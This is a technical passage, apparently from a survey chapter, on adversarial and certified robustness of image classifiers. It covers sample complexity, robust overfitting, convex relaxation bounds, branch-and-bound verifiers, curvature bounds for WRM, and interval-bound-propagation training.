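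One labelled example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier. Multiplying the example by its label gives a noisy copy of $\theta^\star$, and a linear classifier with these weights has at most 1% error with high probability. Robustness takes many more. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius ε up to ¼, and noise at the top of the allowed range, the number of examples $n$ required satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c',$$

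where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. Quadrupling the number of pixels thus roughly doubles the number of examples needed, whereas one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy.

The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta^\star$ is an image $\bar z$. If $n$ is small, every pixel in $\bar z$ is smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from each input of the first class and add it to each input of the second. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier gets half of the inputs wrong on average. The attacker doesn't need to see the classifier, because the same perturbation for each class works against all classifiers.

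This is compatible with the claim by Sinha and colleagues that moderate robustness requires essentially no more data than non-robust training. Their theorem has the same dependence on $n$ as standard theorems for non-robust training, but those theorems are pessimistic. A linear classifier in this example has $d$ parameters, so the term $\sqrt{d/n}$ falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $d$. That is already far more than the roughly $\sqrt d$ examples that robustness requires, so the theorem doesn't reveal the extra data needed for robustness.

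MNIST is an unusually easy case. In Schmidt and colleagues' second example, every pixel is 1 or −1. A single labelled image is then enough for robustness to any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, provided the classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearer value, which undoes the attack. MNIST images are almost black and white, and adding a similar fixed layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training images needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Low certified error on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will generalise on colour photographs.

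Results on real data match the theory. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than accuracy under attack did. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues found that the gap between training and test accuracy under attack grew from 18 percentage points at ε = 2/255 to 30 at 4/255 and 49 at 8/255. They also trained networks at 8/255 with adversarial perturbations applied to only some of the images. Perturbing all of the images instead of half raised accuracy under attack from 75.85% to 96.08% on the training data, but only from 43.23% to 46.61% on the test data.

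### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually improve or hold steady on test data when trained for longer than necessary. Rice and colleagues reported in 2020 that this does not hold for adversarial training. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Test error under attack fell to a low of 46.8% partway through training, then rose to 53.9% by epoch 200. Test loss rose more steeply than the error, so the network was becoming more confident in its mistakes. Stopping early prevented these rises, but penalties on large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, did not.

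Bennouna and colleagues explain the gap between training and test loss by splitting it into two parts. One is the ordinary overfitting that would occur if the perturbed images were a fixed dataset. The other, which is never negative, arises because the attacker adapts to the network. Training prepares a network for the perturbations that worked against it on the training images, but on new images the attacker can find different ones. The proof assumes the trained network and its adversary form a saddle point, meaning neither could do better by changing alone. This assumption holds for convex losses but not in general for neural networks.

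Polytope training seems less prone to this kind of overfitting when the dataset is large, because its bound restricts the network heavily. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting on Fashion-MNIST, and Song and colleagues measured a near-zero gap there. The Yale Face results show that the bound does not prevent overfitting when the network can fit a small training set.

### Building sampling error into the adversary

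A Wasserstein budget allows for perturbed images but not for an unrepresentative training set. Bennouna and colleagues therefore add a second step. Their adversary first perturbs every training image within a norm ball and may replace a share α of the images, which models tampering with the training data. It can then shift the resulting distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to $r$. This second step mostly changes the weight of each image, which is how one random sample differs from another.

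Let $L_{\mathrm{HR}}$ be the worst expected loss that this adversary can cause. If the attacks at test time stay strictly inside the allowed ball, and fewer than a share α of the training examples are corrupt, then

$$\Pr\big[L_{\mathrm{HR}}(\theta)\ge L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta)\ \text{for all }\theta\big]\;\ge\;1-e^{-rn+O(1)}.$$

Unlike the theorem of Sinha and colleagues, this one does not depend on the number of weights, which is its main advantage for deep networks. But its $O(1)$ term depends on the size of the space of possible inputs, which is vast for images. With 60,000 examples and $r=0.001$, the exponent $-rn$ is −60, and the hidden constant could easily outweigh it.

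A larger $r$ makes the bound more likely to hold but also looser. The adversary may put some weight on the worst input in the whole space, even if it resembles no training image. If every training example has the same adversarial loss, that weight is $1-e^{-r}$, or about 9.5% for $r=0.1$. If the worst possible loss is 10, this alone adds nearly 1 to the bound.

The training algorithm only approximates the bound. It uses PGD to search for the worst perturbations and substitutes the highest loss in the current batch for the worst possible loss. Both shortcuts can give values that are too low. The training loss stayed above the test loss in the experiments, but this does not prove that the bound holds. One could restore the proof by using an upper bound on each example's loss, such as Wong and Kolter's robust loss, and a valid upper limit on the worst possible loss.

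The method works moderately well as a remedy for overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, its final error under attack was 49.6%, compared with 53.9% for PGD training, and training took less than 6% longer. PGD training with early stopping did better, at 46.9%. Bennouna and colleagues argue that the right moment to stop may be hard to find in practice, since the error changes quickly around its lowest point.

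### More training data

More training data often helps adversarial training, as it did for the CIFAR-10 networks that Bai and colleagues tested, but not always. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes an earlier proof that more data can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one, and reports that more data can also lower a robust model's accuracy on unperturbed test data.

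Results so far suggest that more data helps polytope training up to a point. Song and colleagues' network, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, had a verified test accuracy of 44.23% at ε = 1.5/255. Wong and colleagues' residual network, trained on all 50,000, reached 53.89% at the larger radius of 2/255, though the two networks differ in design. With the full training set, however, the difficulty becomes fitting the training images rather than generalising from them. Song and colleagues report that a polytope network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at 2/255 classifies fewer than 70% of its own training images correctly, even without an attack, so adding more images is unlikely to help much until the network can fit the ones it already has.

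## Why several layers make both guarantees harder

Both methods bound a worst case that nobody knows how to compute quickly for every network, and extra layers tend to weaken both bounds. In the polytope method, the slack from relaxing one layer widens the ranges in the next. In WRM, the layers can multiply the curvature of the loss, which requires a larger penalty γ and so reduces the certified budget.

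### The reduction from 3-SAT

Sinha and colleagues use a reduction from 3-SAT to prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. They credit this argument to Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex. A 3-SAT formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. A fast method for all formulas would give fast methods for every problem in the class NP, and few researchers expect one to exist.

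The reduction turns a formula into a network. A simplified version needs only one hidden layer. Give each variable an input $x_i$ between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so that the inputs fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point with every coordinate ½. Let the network compute

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{relu}(2x_i-1)+\mathrm{relu}(1-2x_i)\big]+\sum_{c=1}^{m}\big[1-\mathrm{relu}(1-s_c(x))\big],$$

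where $s_c$ adds up the terms of clause $c$. For "a or b or not c", it is $a+b+(1-c)$.

- Each bracket in the first sum equals $|2x_i-1|$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only at 0 and 1.
- Each bracket in the second sum equals $s_c$ or 1, whichever is smaller. If all inputs are 0 or 1, it is 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one.

So $f$ can reach $n+m$ exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. If no assignment does, $f$ never exceeds $n+m-1$, because rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves at least one clause false. If rounding moved that clause's three inputs by a total of δ, then before rounding the first sum was at least 2δ below its maximum and the clause's bracket was at least 1 − δ below its maximum, so the total shortfall was at least 1.

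With the margin defined as $n+m-\tfrac12-f(x)$, an attack on this network succeeds exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method that always finds the worst perturbation would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The lemma shows that hard weights exist, but not how hard a particular trained network is to check. A network with $k$ unstable units has at most $2^k$ linear pieces to check, so one with few unstable units may be easy. Salman and colleagues ran the integer-programming solver of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour limit. It found the exact error of every network trained on the polytope bound, but often ran out of time on networks with ordinary or PGD training. They also note that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change to one input of a network with 300 units. The lemma also doesn't rule out quick lower bounds that succeed on many inputs.

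Only replacing the ReLUs with smooth units leaves the difficulty in place. If we multiply the weights into each hidden unit by a number $t$, divide the weights out of it by $t$, and replace the ReLU with an ELU, the unit's contribution changes by at most $1/t$. There are $2n+m$ units, so setting $t=4(2n+m)$ changes $f$ by at most ¼, and we can still tell from the sign of the worst margin whether the formula has a solution. But the curvature of this network grows with $t$. WRM's inner problem is easy only when γ exceeds a threshold set by the curvature, and here that threshold would rise with the size of the formula.

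### How slack accumulates in the polytope bound

The triangle for an unstable ReLU depends on the range from $l$ to $u$. If the computed range is wider than the true one, the triangle is too large, and a unit that is always on or always off may count as unstable. The next layer multiplies this slack by its weights, so its ranges are even looser.

A chain built from network (b) makes the growth easy to follow. The input $h$ lies between −1 and 1. Each hidden layer has two separate ReLUs that both receive $h$, and the next layer's $h$ is four times the first output minus four times the second. The two outputs are equal, so the true value of $h$ is 0 after the first hidden layer and stays there. The bounds on its size are:

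| Hidden layers passed | True size of $h$ | Polytope bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 256 |
| 5 | 0 | 32 | 1,024 |

If the computed range is −r to r, the triangle allows one unit to output $r/2$ at $h=0$ while the other outputs 0. Multiplying by 4 then doubles the range to −2r to 2r. Intervals allow outputs of $r$ and 0, so their range quadruples. If the true range were used after the first layer, every later unit would be stable and every later bound exact, so extra effort helps most in the early layers.

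The same growth explains why, at ε = 0.05, plain intervals gave ranges over 600 times too wide for both outputs of Wong and Kolter's random network with four hidden layers. Intervals are exact in the first hidden layer, so all of this excess builds up over the next four layers of weights, by a factor of about five per layer on average.

The polytope stayed close to the true outputs at that radius, but in Wong and Kolter's drawings it is much looser at ε = 0.1 and 0.25.

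### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that a better solver can narrow the gap between certificates and attacks only so far. They considered methods that replace each layer's nonlinearity with a convex set, given a separate range for each unit. For ReLU networks, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the linear program with triangles and the tightest $l$ and $u$ that the same relaxation can supply. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

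One can also form a dual by attaching multipliers to the original ReLU equations instead of the triangles. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from this dual is the same as that of the triangle program, even though the dual starts from the exact network.

They then computed the limit, which is what took more than 22 CPU-years. Some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units were:

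| Training | ε | Error under PGD | Upper bound, integer solver | Upper bound, best triangle program | Upper bound, $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 6.06% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
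| polytope | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| polytope | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

For the networks with ordinary or PGD training, solving the relaxed problem exactly closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between $J$ and PGD. The rest of the gap comes from the relaxation itself or from attacks that PGD missed. For the polytope-trained networks, the best triangle program came within about one percentage point of the true error at these radii, but a classifier with 36% or 83% worst-case error is of little use.

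Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbation that PGD could find, using ten images per dataset. On MNIST, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller for networks with ordinary or PGD training, and less than 1.5 times smaller after polytope training. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all networks. PGD can miss closer adversarial examples, which may explain part of these gaps.

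The barrier limits how well a method can verify a given network, but it does not limit training in the same way, because training could still find accurate networks for which the relaxation is tight. Salman and colleagues make this point, citing good results from training with interval bounds.

### Tighter relaxations

The triangle relaxation bounds a ReLU's output using only the weighted sum entering it, not the individual inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* relaxes the sum and the ReLU together. Take the unit $z=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1. Since $x_1+x_2-1$ ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle gives $z\le(x_1+x_2)/2$. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ this allows an output of ½, although the true output is 0. The joint relaxation gives $z\le x_1$ and $z\le x_2$, which forces the output to 0 there.

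The improvement for one unit can grow in proportion to its number of inputs, but the number of inequalities can grow exponentially. The paper gives an algorithm that finds the most violated inequality in linear time, so a solver can start with the triangles and add inequalities only as needed.

The paper tests two versions of its method. The fast version passes linear bounds back through the network, much as Wong and Kolter do, and then improves them once with the new inequalities. The slower version adds the inequalities to a linear program in three rounds. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified and the average time per image. The first three networks are fully connected and were trained on MNIST without adversarial training. The last is a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD.

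| Method | 6 layers of 100 units, ε = 0.026 | 6 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly (fast linear bounds) | 160 (0.7 s) | 292 (2.4 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| Triangle program | 201 (51 s) | 344 (218 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| New inequalities, fast version | 279 (8.7 s) | 477 (25 s) | 392 (57 s) | 390 (15 s) |
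| New inequalities, linear program | 429 (137 s) | 601 (403 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| kPoly (several units at once) | 441 | 574 | 506 | 399 |
| Images on which no attack succeeded | 842 | 901 | 911 | 482 |

The fast version verified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks in the paper, usually in much less time, so the barrier can be passed with moderate computation. But the best method still leaves at least 300 images undecided on each of the three fully connected networks.

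Every method in the table verified 11% to 18% fewer images on the network with nine layers of 200 units than on the one with six, although the attack failed on slightly more images. The triangle program also took 13 times as long on the deeper network. These results fit the account of accumulating slack, but they compare only two networks. With layers of 100 units, DeepPoly and the triangle program verified slightly more images on the deeper network.

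The multi-neuron relaxation kPoly has reported average times of 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image. It tightens the links between units, while the new inequalities tighten each unit on its own, so a verifier could combine them. Semidefinite relaxations also account for interactions within a layer, but they are not always tighter than the triangle relaxation, which can give a better bound when a layer has only one unit.

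### Branch and bound

All these relaxations are incomplete, which means that they can fail to decide whether an input is safe. A complete verifier continues until it has either a proof or a counterexample. Most do so by branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, stop, because the input is safe.
2. Search for an adversarial example. If the search finds one, stop, because the input is unsafe.
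3. Otherwise split the problem in two, for example by assuming that one unstable unit is on in the first half and off in the second.
4. Repeat the procedure for each half, and discard any part whose bound is positive.

Network (b) with $b=0.3$ is safe even though $J$ is −0.2, and a single split on whether the input of the subtracted unit is positive is enough to prove it. If the input is positive, the subtracted unit outputs $x$ and the added unit outputs at least $x$, so the margin is at least 0.3. Otherwise, the subtracted unit outputs 0 and the added unit outputs at least 0, so the margin is again at least 0.3.

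In the worst case, $k$ unstable units require $2^k$ parts, or about a billion for 30 units. Bounds make the method practical by eliminating whole groups of combinations at once. Tjeng and colleagues counted up to 121 unstable units on average in Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST network, which could give over $10^{36}$ combinations, but their solver still determined the exact error.

In branch and bound, computing the bound for each part takes most of the time, as De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*. A tighter bound eliminates more parts but takes longer to compute. They built two dual solvers that run on graphics cards and handle the joint relaxation of sum and ReLU. By weak duality, either solver can stop at any time with a valid bound, and both obtain better bounds than standard software in about a tenth of the time. Their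 verifier starts with looser bounds that are faster to compute and switches to tighter ones adaptively.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear bounds like those behind $J$. The α stands for the tunable slopes of unstable units, and the β for the multipliers on the constraints that splitting adds. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe it as the state of the art in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). A graphics card can process tens of thousands of parts at once, so the verifier can work with a fairly loose bound on each.

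Li and colleagues apply it to control systems, for instance to prove that a controller keeps a system stable. Their first example has one input and two hidden layers of 16 units, with a time limit of 30 seconds. With so few inputs, the verifier can split the input ranges directly. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would give $2^{784}$ boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on units instead.

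A verifier can only certify robustness that a network already has. For the ordinary network above, PGD finds adversarial examples for 53% of test images at ε = 0.05, so no verifier can bring its certified error at that ε below 53%.

### How curvature compounds in WRM

WRM has no triangles, but its guarantee depends on how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and that also gets worse with depth. For a function $f$, let $L(f)$ bound its slope and $\beta(f)$ its curvature, meaning how fast its slope can change. (The condition γ > L in the section on WRM used the letter L for this curvature.) In one dimension, differentiating $g(f(x))$ twice gives

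$$(g\circ f)''=g''(f)\,(f')^2+g'(f)\,f''.$$

Bounding each factor separately gives a rule that also holds for layers with many units:

$$\beta(g\circ f)\;\le\;\beta(g)\,L(f)^2+L(g)\,\beta(f).$$

The slope of the earlier layers enters squared. If $f$ doubles distances, a small change in the input moves twice as far along the curve of $g$, and the chain rule then doubles the resulting change in slope.

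Suppose that every layer has $L=2$ and β = 1, and count the loss as the last layer. Each new layer doubles the slope bound, and the curvature bound goes from 1 to $1\times2^2+2\times1=6$, then to $1\times4^2+2\times6=28$, and so on. With the squared Euclidean cost, γ must exceed half the curvature:

| Layers | Slope bound | Curvature bound | γ must exceed | Largest radius at which the certificate can limit the error | Longest move of the WRM adversary |
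|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 60 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 248 | 0.053 | 0.065 |

The radius follows from the condition γρ < ln 2, without which the certificate allows an error rate of 100%. At the adversary's optimum, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, which is 2γ times the distance moved, so the longest move is at most the slope bound divided by 2γ. From one layer to five, the radius shrinks by a factor of 22 and the longest move by a factor of 31.

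Real layers may have larger curvature bounds than this. An ELU layer whose weight matrix stretches some direction by 2 can have a curvature bound of up to 4, which would multiply every figure in the curvature column by 4. If instead no layer stretches distances ($L=1$), the curvature bound grows only from 1 to 5 over five layers.

The rule can also be very pessimistic, because it multiplies the slope bounds as if every layer stretched the same direction. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the two together leave the input unchanged. Their combined slope is 1, but the rule gives a bound of 4.

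### Why second derivatives at the data prove little

Sinha and colleagues used an approximate check based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at each training point rather than such a recursion. For their MNIST network, γ ≈ 0.37 requires a curvature below 0.74, which is less than the table's value for even one layer.

A smooth loss can pass the check and still defeat the search. Take the data point $z_0=0$, the cost $z^2$, γ = ½ and the loss

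$$\ell(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(z-1)}},$$

which is almost flat near 0 and climbs steeply to 1 around $z=1$. At the data point, the second derivative of the adversary's objective is about −1, so the objective looks strongly concave. Gradient ascent stays near 0 and returns a surrogate value of about 0. The true maximum is about 0.29, at $z\approx1.14$. Since the loss has a curvature of up to 38.5, only γ > 19.2 would rule out this error in advance.

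Moving an example is worthwhile only if the loss rises by at least γ times the squared distance. With losses between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.37, the maximum could therefore be up to $\sqrt{10/0.37}\approx5.2$ away from the original example, more than half the average norm of an MNIST image. The Hessian at the original example gives the curvature only at that point. Extending the result to everywhere within that distance would also require a bound on how fast the Hessian changes, which is a bound on third derivatives.

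### Bounding the curvature of a deep network

A proof therefore needs a bound on the curvature over a whole region. The recursion uses only the weights to compute a bound that holds for all inputs. A designer can improve this bound by restricting the weights. Wong and Kolter mention Parseval networks, which use a penalty during training to keep layers from stretching ℓ2 distances. The curvature bound then grows roughly linearly with depth instead of exponentially. But a network whose scores change slowly also tends to have small margins, which keep the cross-entropy loss high.

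A less wasteful bound uses the formula for the Hessian. For one hidden layer with output $\sum_j a_j\sigma(w_j^\top x+b_j)$, where σ is the ELU, it is

$$\nabla^2 f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma''(w_j^\top x+b_j)\,w_jw_j^\top .$$

The second derivative of an ELU lies between 0 and 1, so only units with a positive output weight can curve the function upwards. WRM only needs a limit on upward curvature, because downward curvature makes the adversary's problem easier. For $\mathrm{ELU}(x)-\mathrm{ELU}(-x)$, counting only the unit with a positive weight gives an upward curvature bound of 1, while the recursion gives 2.

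Restricting the bound to the ball that the adversary might search makes it tighter. An ELU whose input stays positive throughout the ball is linear there and adds no curvature, and one whose input stays below −3 has a second derivative of at most $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. Finding such units requires lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ on every unit's input, as in the polytope method. General bounding software can help, because α,β-CROWN accepts any function built from operations it supports. Li and colleagues note that it also handles Jacobians, the matrices of first derivatives. A Hessian is a larger expression of the same kind, with 784 × 784 entries for an MNIST image.

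With several hidden layers, the formula also contains products of slopes and curvatures from different layers, and loose ranges in early layers loosen every later factor. The curvature bound for a deep smooth network therefore accumulates slack, as the polytope bound does, and it also grows because the curvature itself grows.

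## Certified training with intervals and what it achieves today

Polytope training spends most of its computation finding tight ranges for the hidden units. Most later methods use plain intervals instead, although these were over 600 times too wide on Wong and Kolter's random network. Training on such loose bounds often gives higher certified accuracy (100% minus the certified error) than training on tighter ones.

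### Interval bound propagation through one layer

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned interval bound propagation (IBP) into a competitive training method. IBP describes the possible inputs to a layer as a box, with a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$ for each coordinate. If the layer computes $Wz+b$, the new box has

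$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute weights. The absolute values appear because the worst case moves each input in whichever direction raises the sum. The ReLU then acts separately on the lower end $\mu'-r'$ and the upper end $\mu'+r'$.

For example, take two inputs with centre (0.5, 0.2) and radius 0.1, and let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

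The new centre is (0.1, 0.7) and the new radius is (0.3, 0.4), so the two sums range from −0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.3 to 1.1. After the ReLU, the ranges are 0 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 1.1.

Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound at the output by bounding the margin directly instead of bounding each score. Suppose the correct class scores $z_1+2z_2$ and its only rival scores $z_1+z_2$. If separate intervals put the first score at 0.6 or more and the second at 1.5 or less, they guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.9. Subtracting the scores first leaves $z_2$, which is at least 0.3, so the example is safe.

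The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at the worst margins that the intervals allow. Training starts with the ordinary loss alone and ε = 0, then gradually raises ε and shifts weight to the interval loss until the two losses have equal weight.

Gowal and colleagues reduced the certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.1 from Wong and colleagues' 3.67% to 2.23%, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they reached 8.05%, compared with 43.10% for the best single polytope network. Besides the different bound, their largest network had 230,000 hidden units, and they certified the trained networks with an integer-programming solver instead of IBP.

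### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared bounds by training the same networks with each one and certifying each network with the bound used to train it. They scored each bound's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinarily trained MNIST network over a range of radii, so a higher score means a tighter bound. The certified accuracies below are for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

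| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from above with the same chord as Wong and Kolter, and from below with either the line $z=0$ or the line $z=\hat z$, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds. CROWN-IBP computes the ranges of the hidden units with intervals and uses CROWN only for the final margin. The hBox bound treats linear layers exactly and unstable ReLUs as intervals.

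The ranking is odd because hBox is provably tighter than IBP. hBox can certify any network that IBP can, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox. Jovanović and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the optimisation and proposed the two properties in the table's middle columns as an explanation.

A bound is continuous if a tiny change in the weights can't make it jump. Consider the output $1+\mathrm{relu}(x+w)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, where $w$ is a weight between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1. CROWN gives 1 when $w\le0$. When $w$ becomes positive, CROWN switches to a different lower line for the ReLU and gives $w$, so the bound drops from 1 to 0. The gradient is zero just before the drop, so it doesn't indicate that the bound is about to fall. Wong and Kolter's bound is $(1+w^2)/2$, which is looser than CROWN's for negative $w$ but has no jump.

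Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the interval bounds are piecewise linear, however deep the network is. Wong and Kolter's bound contains the slope $u/(u-l)$ at every unstable unit, and products and sums of these fractions accumulate across layers. This makes the bound a ratio of polynomials, whose degree could be as high as 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 units. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

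Some of the evidence for continuity comes from a direct experiment by Jovanović and colleagues. They loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU, and varied the number of jumps in the amount of widening. At one setting, certified accuracy on MNIST was 78.3% with the fewest jumps, 68.0% with a hundred times as many, and 11.3% with a thousand times as many, although the bounds were about equally tight. The number of jumps made no difference when there was very little widening.

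They have no comparable experiment for sensitivity. They showed that Wong and Kolter's bound becomes highly sensitive early in training, and gave an example in which gradient descent got stuck at a poor solution with that bound but reached a better one with IBP. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but improving one property usually harmed another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

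### Smoothing the loss

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* tests the explanation by changing the loss while keeping the same bound. It replaces the loss at the current weights with the average loss over random Gaussian perturbations of those weights. This average is continuous even where the original loss jumps, and narrow dips become shallower or disappear. One version of the method estimates the gradient from loss values alone. A faster version averages gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights, which takes about twice as long as ordinary training on the same bound.

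On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, ordinary training with IBP gave a certified accuracy of 91.23%, compared with 90.04% for DeepPoly, a bound mathematically identical to CROWN. With the faster smoothing method, the tighter DeepPoly bound did better, reaching 91.88% compared with 90.46% for IBP. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters at ε = 2/255, smoothed DeepPoly training reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for one of the best interval-based methods.

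These results support the optimisation account, but smoothing did not remove the puzzle in every case. On the small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, DeepPoly reached 22.19% with the slower smoothing method, while ordinary IBP training reached 25.72%. The paper leaves open whether there are other causes. DeepPoly also takes too much computation for the seven-layer network that most recent studies use, so nobody has tested smoothing on that network.

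The puzzle also depends on the radius. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, DeepPoly reached a certified accuracy of 53.16% even without smoothing, compared with 45.36% for IBP. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that tighter relaxations train better networks for ℓ2 balls and small ℓ∞ balls. This makes sense if loose intervals reduce accuracy more than a difficult optimisation does when ε is small.

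### Intervals around an attack

IBP's weakness is heavy regularisation. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear layers multiply the radius of a box by between 10 and 100, and training has to counteract this growth. Their method, SABR, starts from a much smaller box:

1. Run PGD to find a point in the ball with a high loss.
2. Choose a small radius $\tau=\lambda\epsilon$, with λ between 0 and 1.
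3. Centre a box of radius τ on the point PGD found, moving the centre inwards if the box would stick out of the ball.
4. Pass this box through the network with IBP, and train on the resulting loss.

Shrinking the box can reduce the slack more than proportionally. For a ReLU whose input is centred at −1, an input radius of 2 gives outputs from 0 to 1, but a radius of 1 gives only 0. Müller and colleagues prove that this holds on average whenever inputs are more often negative than positive, as they usually are in trained networks.

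The SABR loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the worst point may lie outside the small box. A low training loss therefore doesn't certify the training examples, whereas it does in Wong and Kolter's method. Certificates come entirely from a separate verifier, which checks the full ball around each test image after training. They are valid even though the loss is unsound, but training with such a loss can produce a network for which the verifier certifies few images.

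### Mixing an attack loss with an interval loss

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, show that the small box is one of many ways to train between an attack and an interval bound. They call a family of losses expressive if a single number α moves it continuously from the loss at an attack point (α = 0) to the full interval loss (α = 1), without ever falling as α rises. SABR qualifies, with λ as α. So do two simpler losses:

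$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{CC-IBP:}\quad & L\big((1-\alpha)\,m_{\mathrm{adv}}+\alpha\,m_{\mathrm{IBP}}\big),\\
\text{MTL-IBP:}\quad & (1-\alpha)\,L(m_{\mathrm{adv}})+\alpha\,L(m_{\mathrm{IBP}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $m_{\mathrm{adv}}$ contains the margins at the attack point and $m_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ the lower bounds from intervals. CC-IBP mixes the margins and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP mixes the losses. With one rival class, an attack margin of 2, an interval bound of −4 and α = 0.1, CC-IBP has a mixed margin of 1.4 and a loss of 0.22. MTL-IBP has a loss of 0.52, of which about 0.4 comes from the interval bound, where the cross-entropy is about 4.

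Both losses matched or beat more complicated methods. De Palma and colleagues found that choosing α to bring the loss closer to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give a better network. A less precise verifier needs a larger α, which makes the network easier to verify but less accurate.

Much of the certified accuracy comes from precise verification. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report that, for an MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, fast bounds alone certified 51.35% of the test images and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. The interval term keeps the network simple enough for branch and bound to finish. Without it, training reduces to ordinary adversarial training, and the verifier runs out of time on most images.

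### Learning from a robust teacher

PGD-trained networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones and withstand attacks better, but they are hard to verify. Two papers from 2026 use such a network as the teacher in knowledge distillation, where a second network, the student, learns to match the teacher's outputs or internal values as well as the labels. In both papers, the teacher and student have the same architecture.

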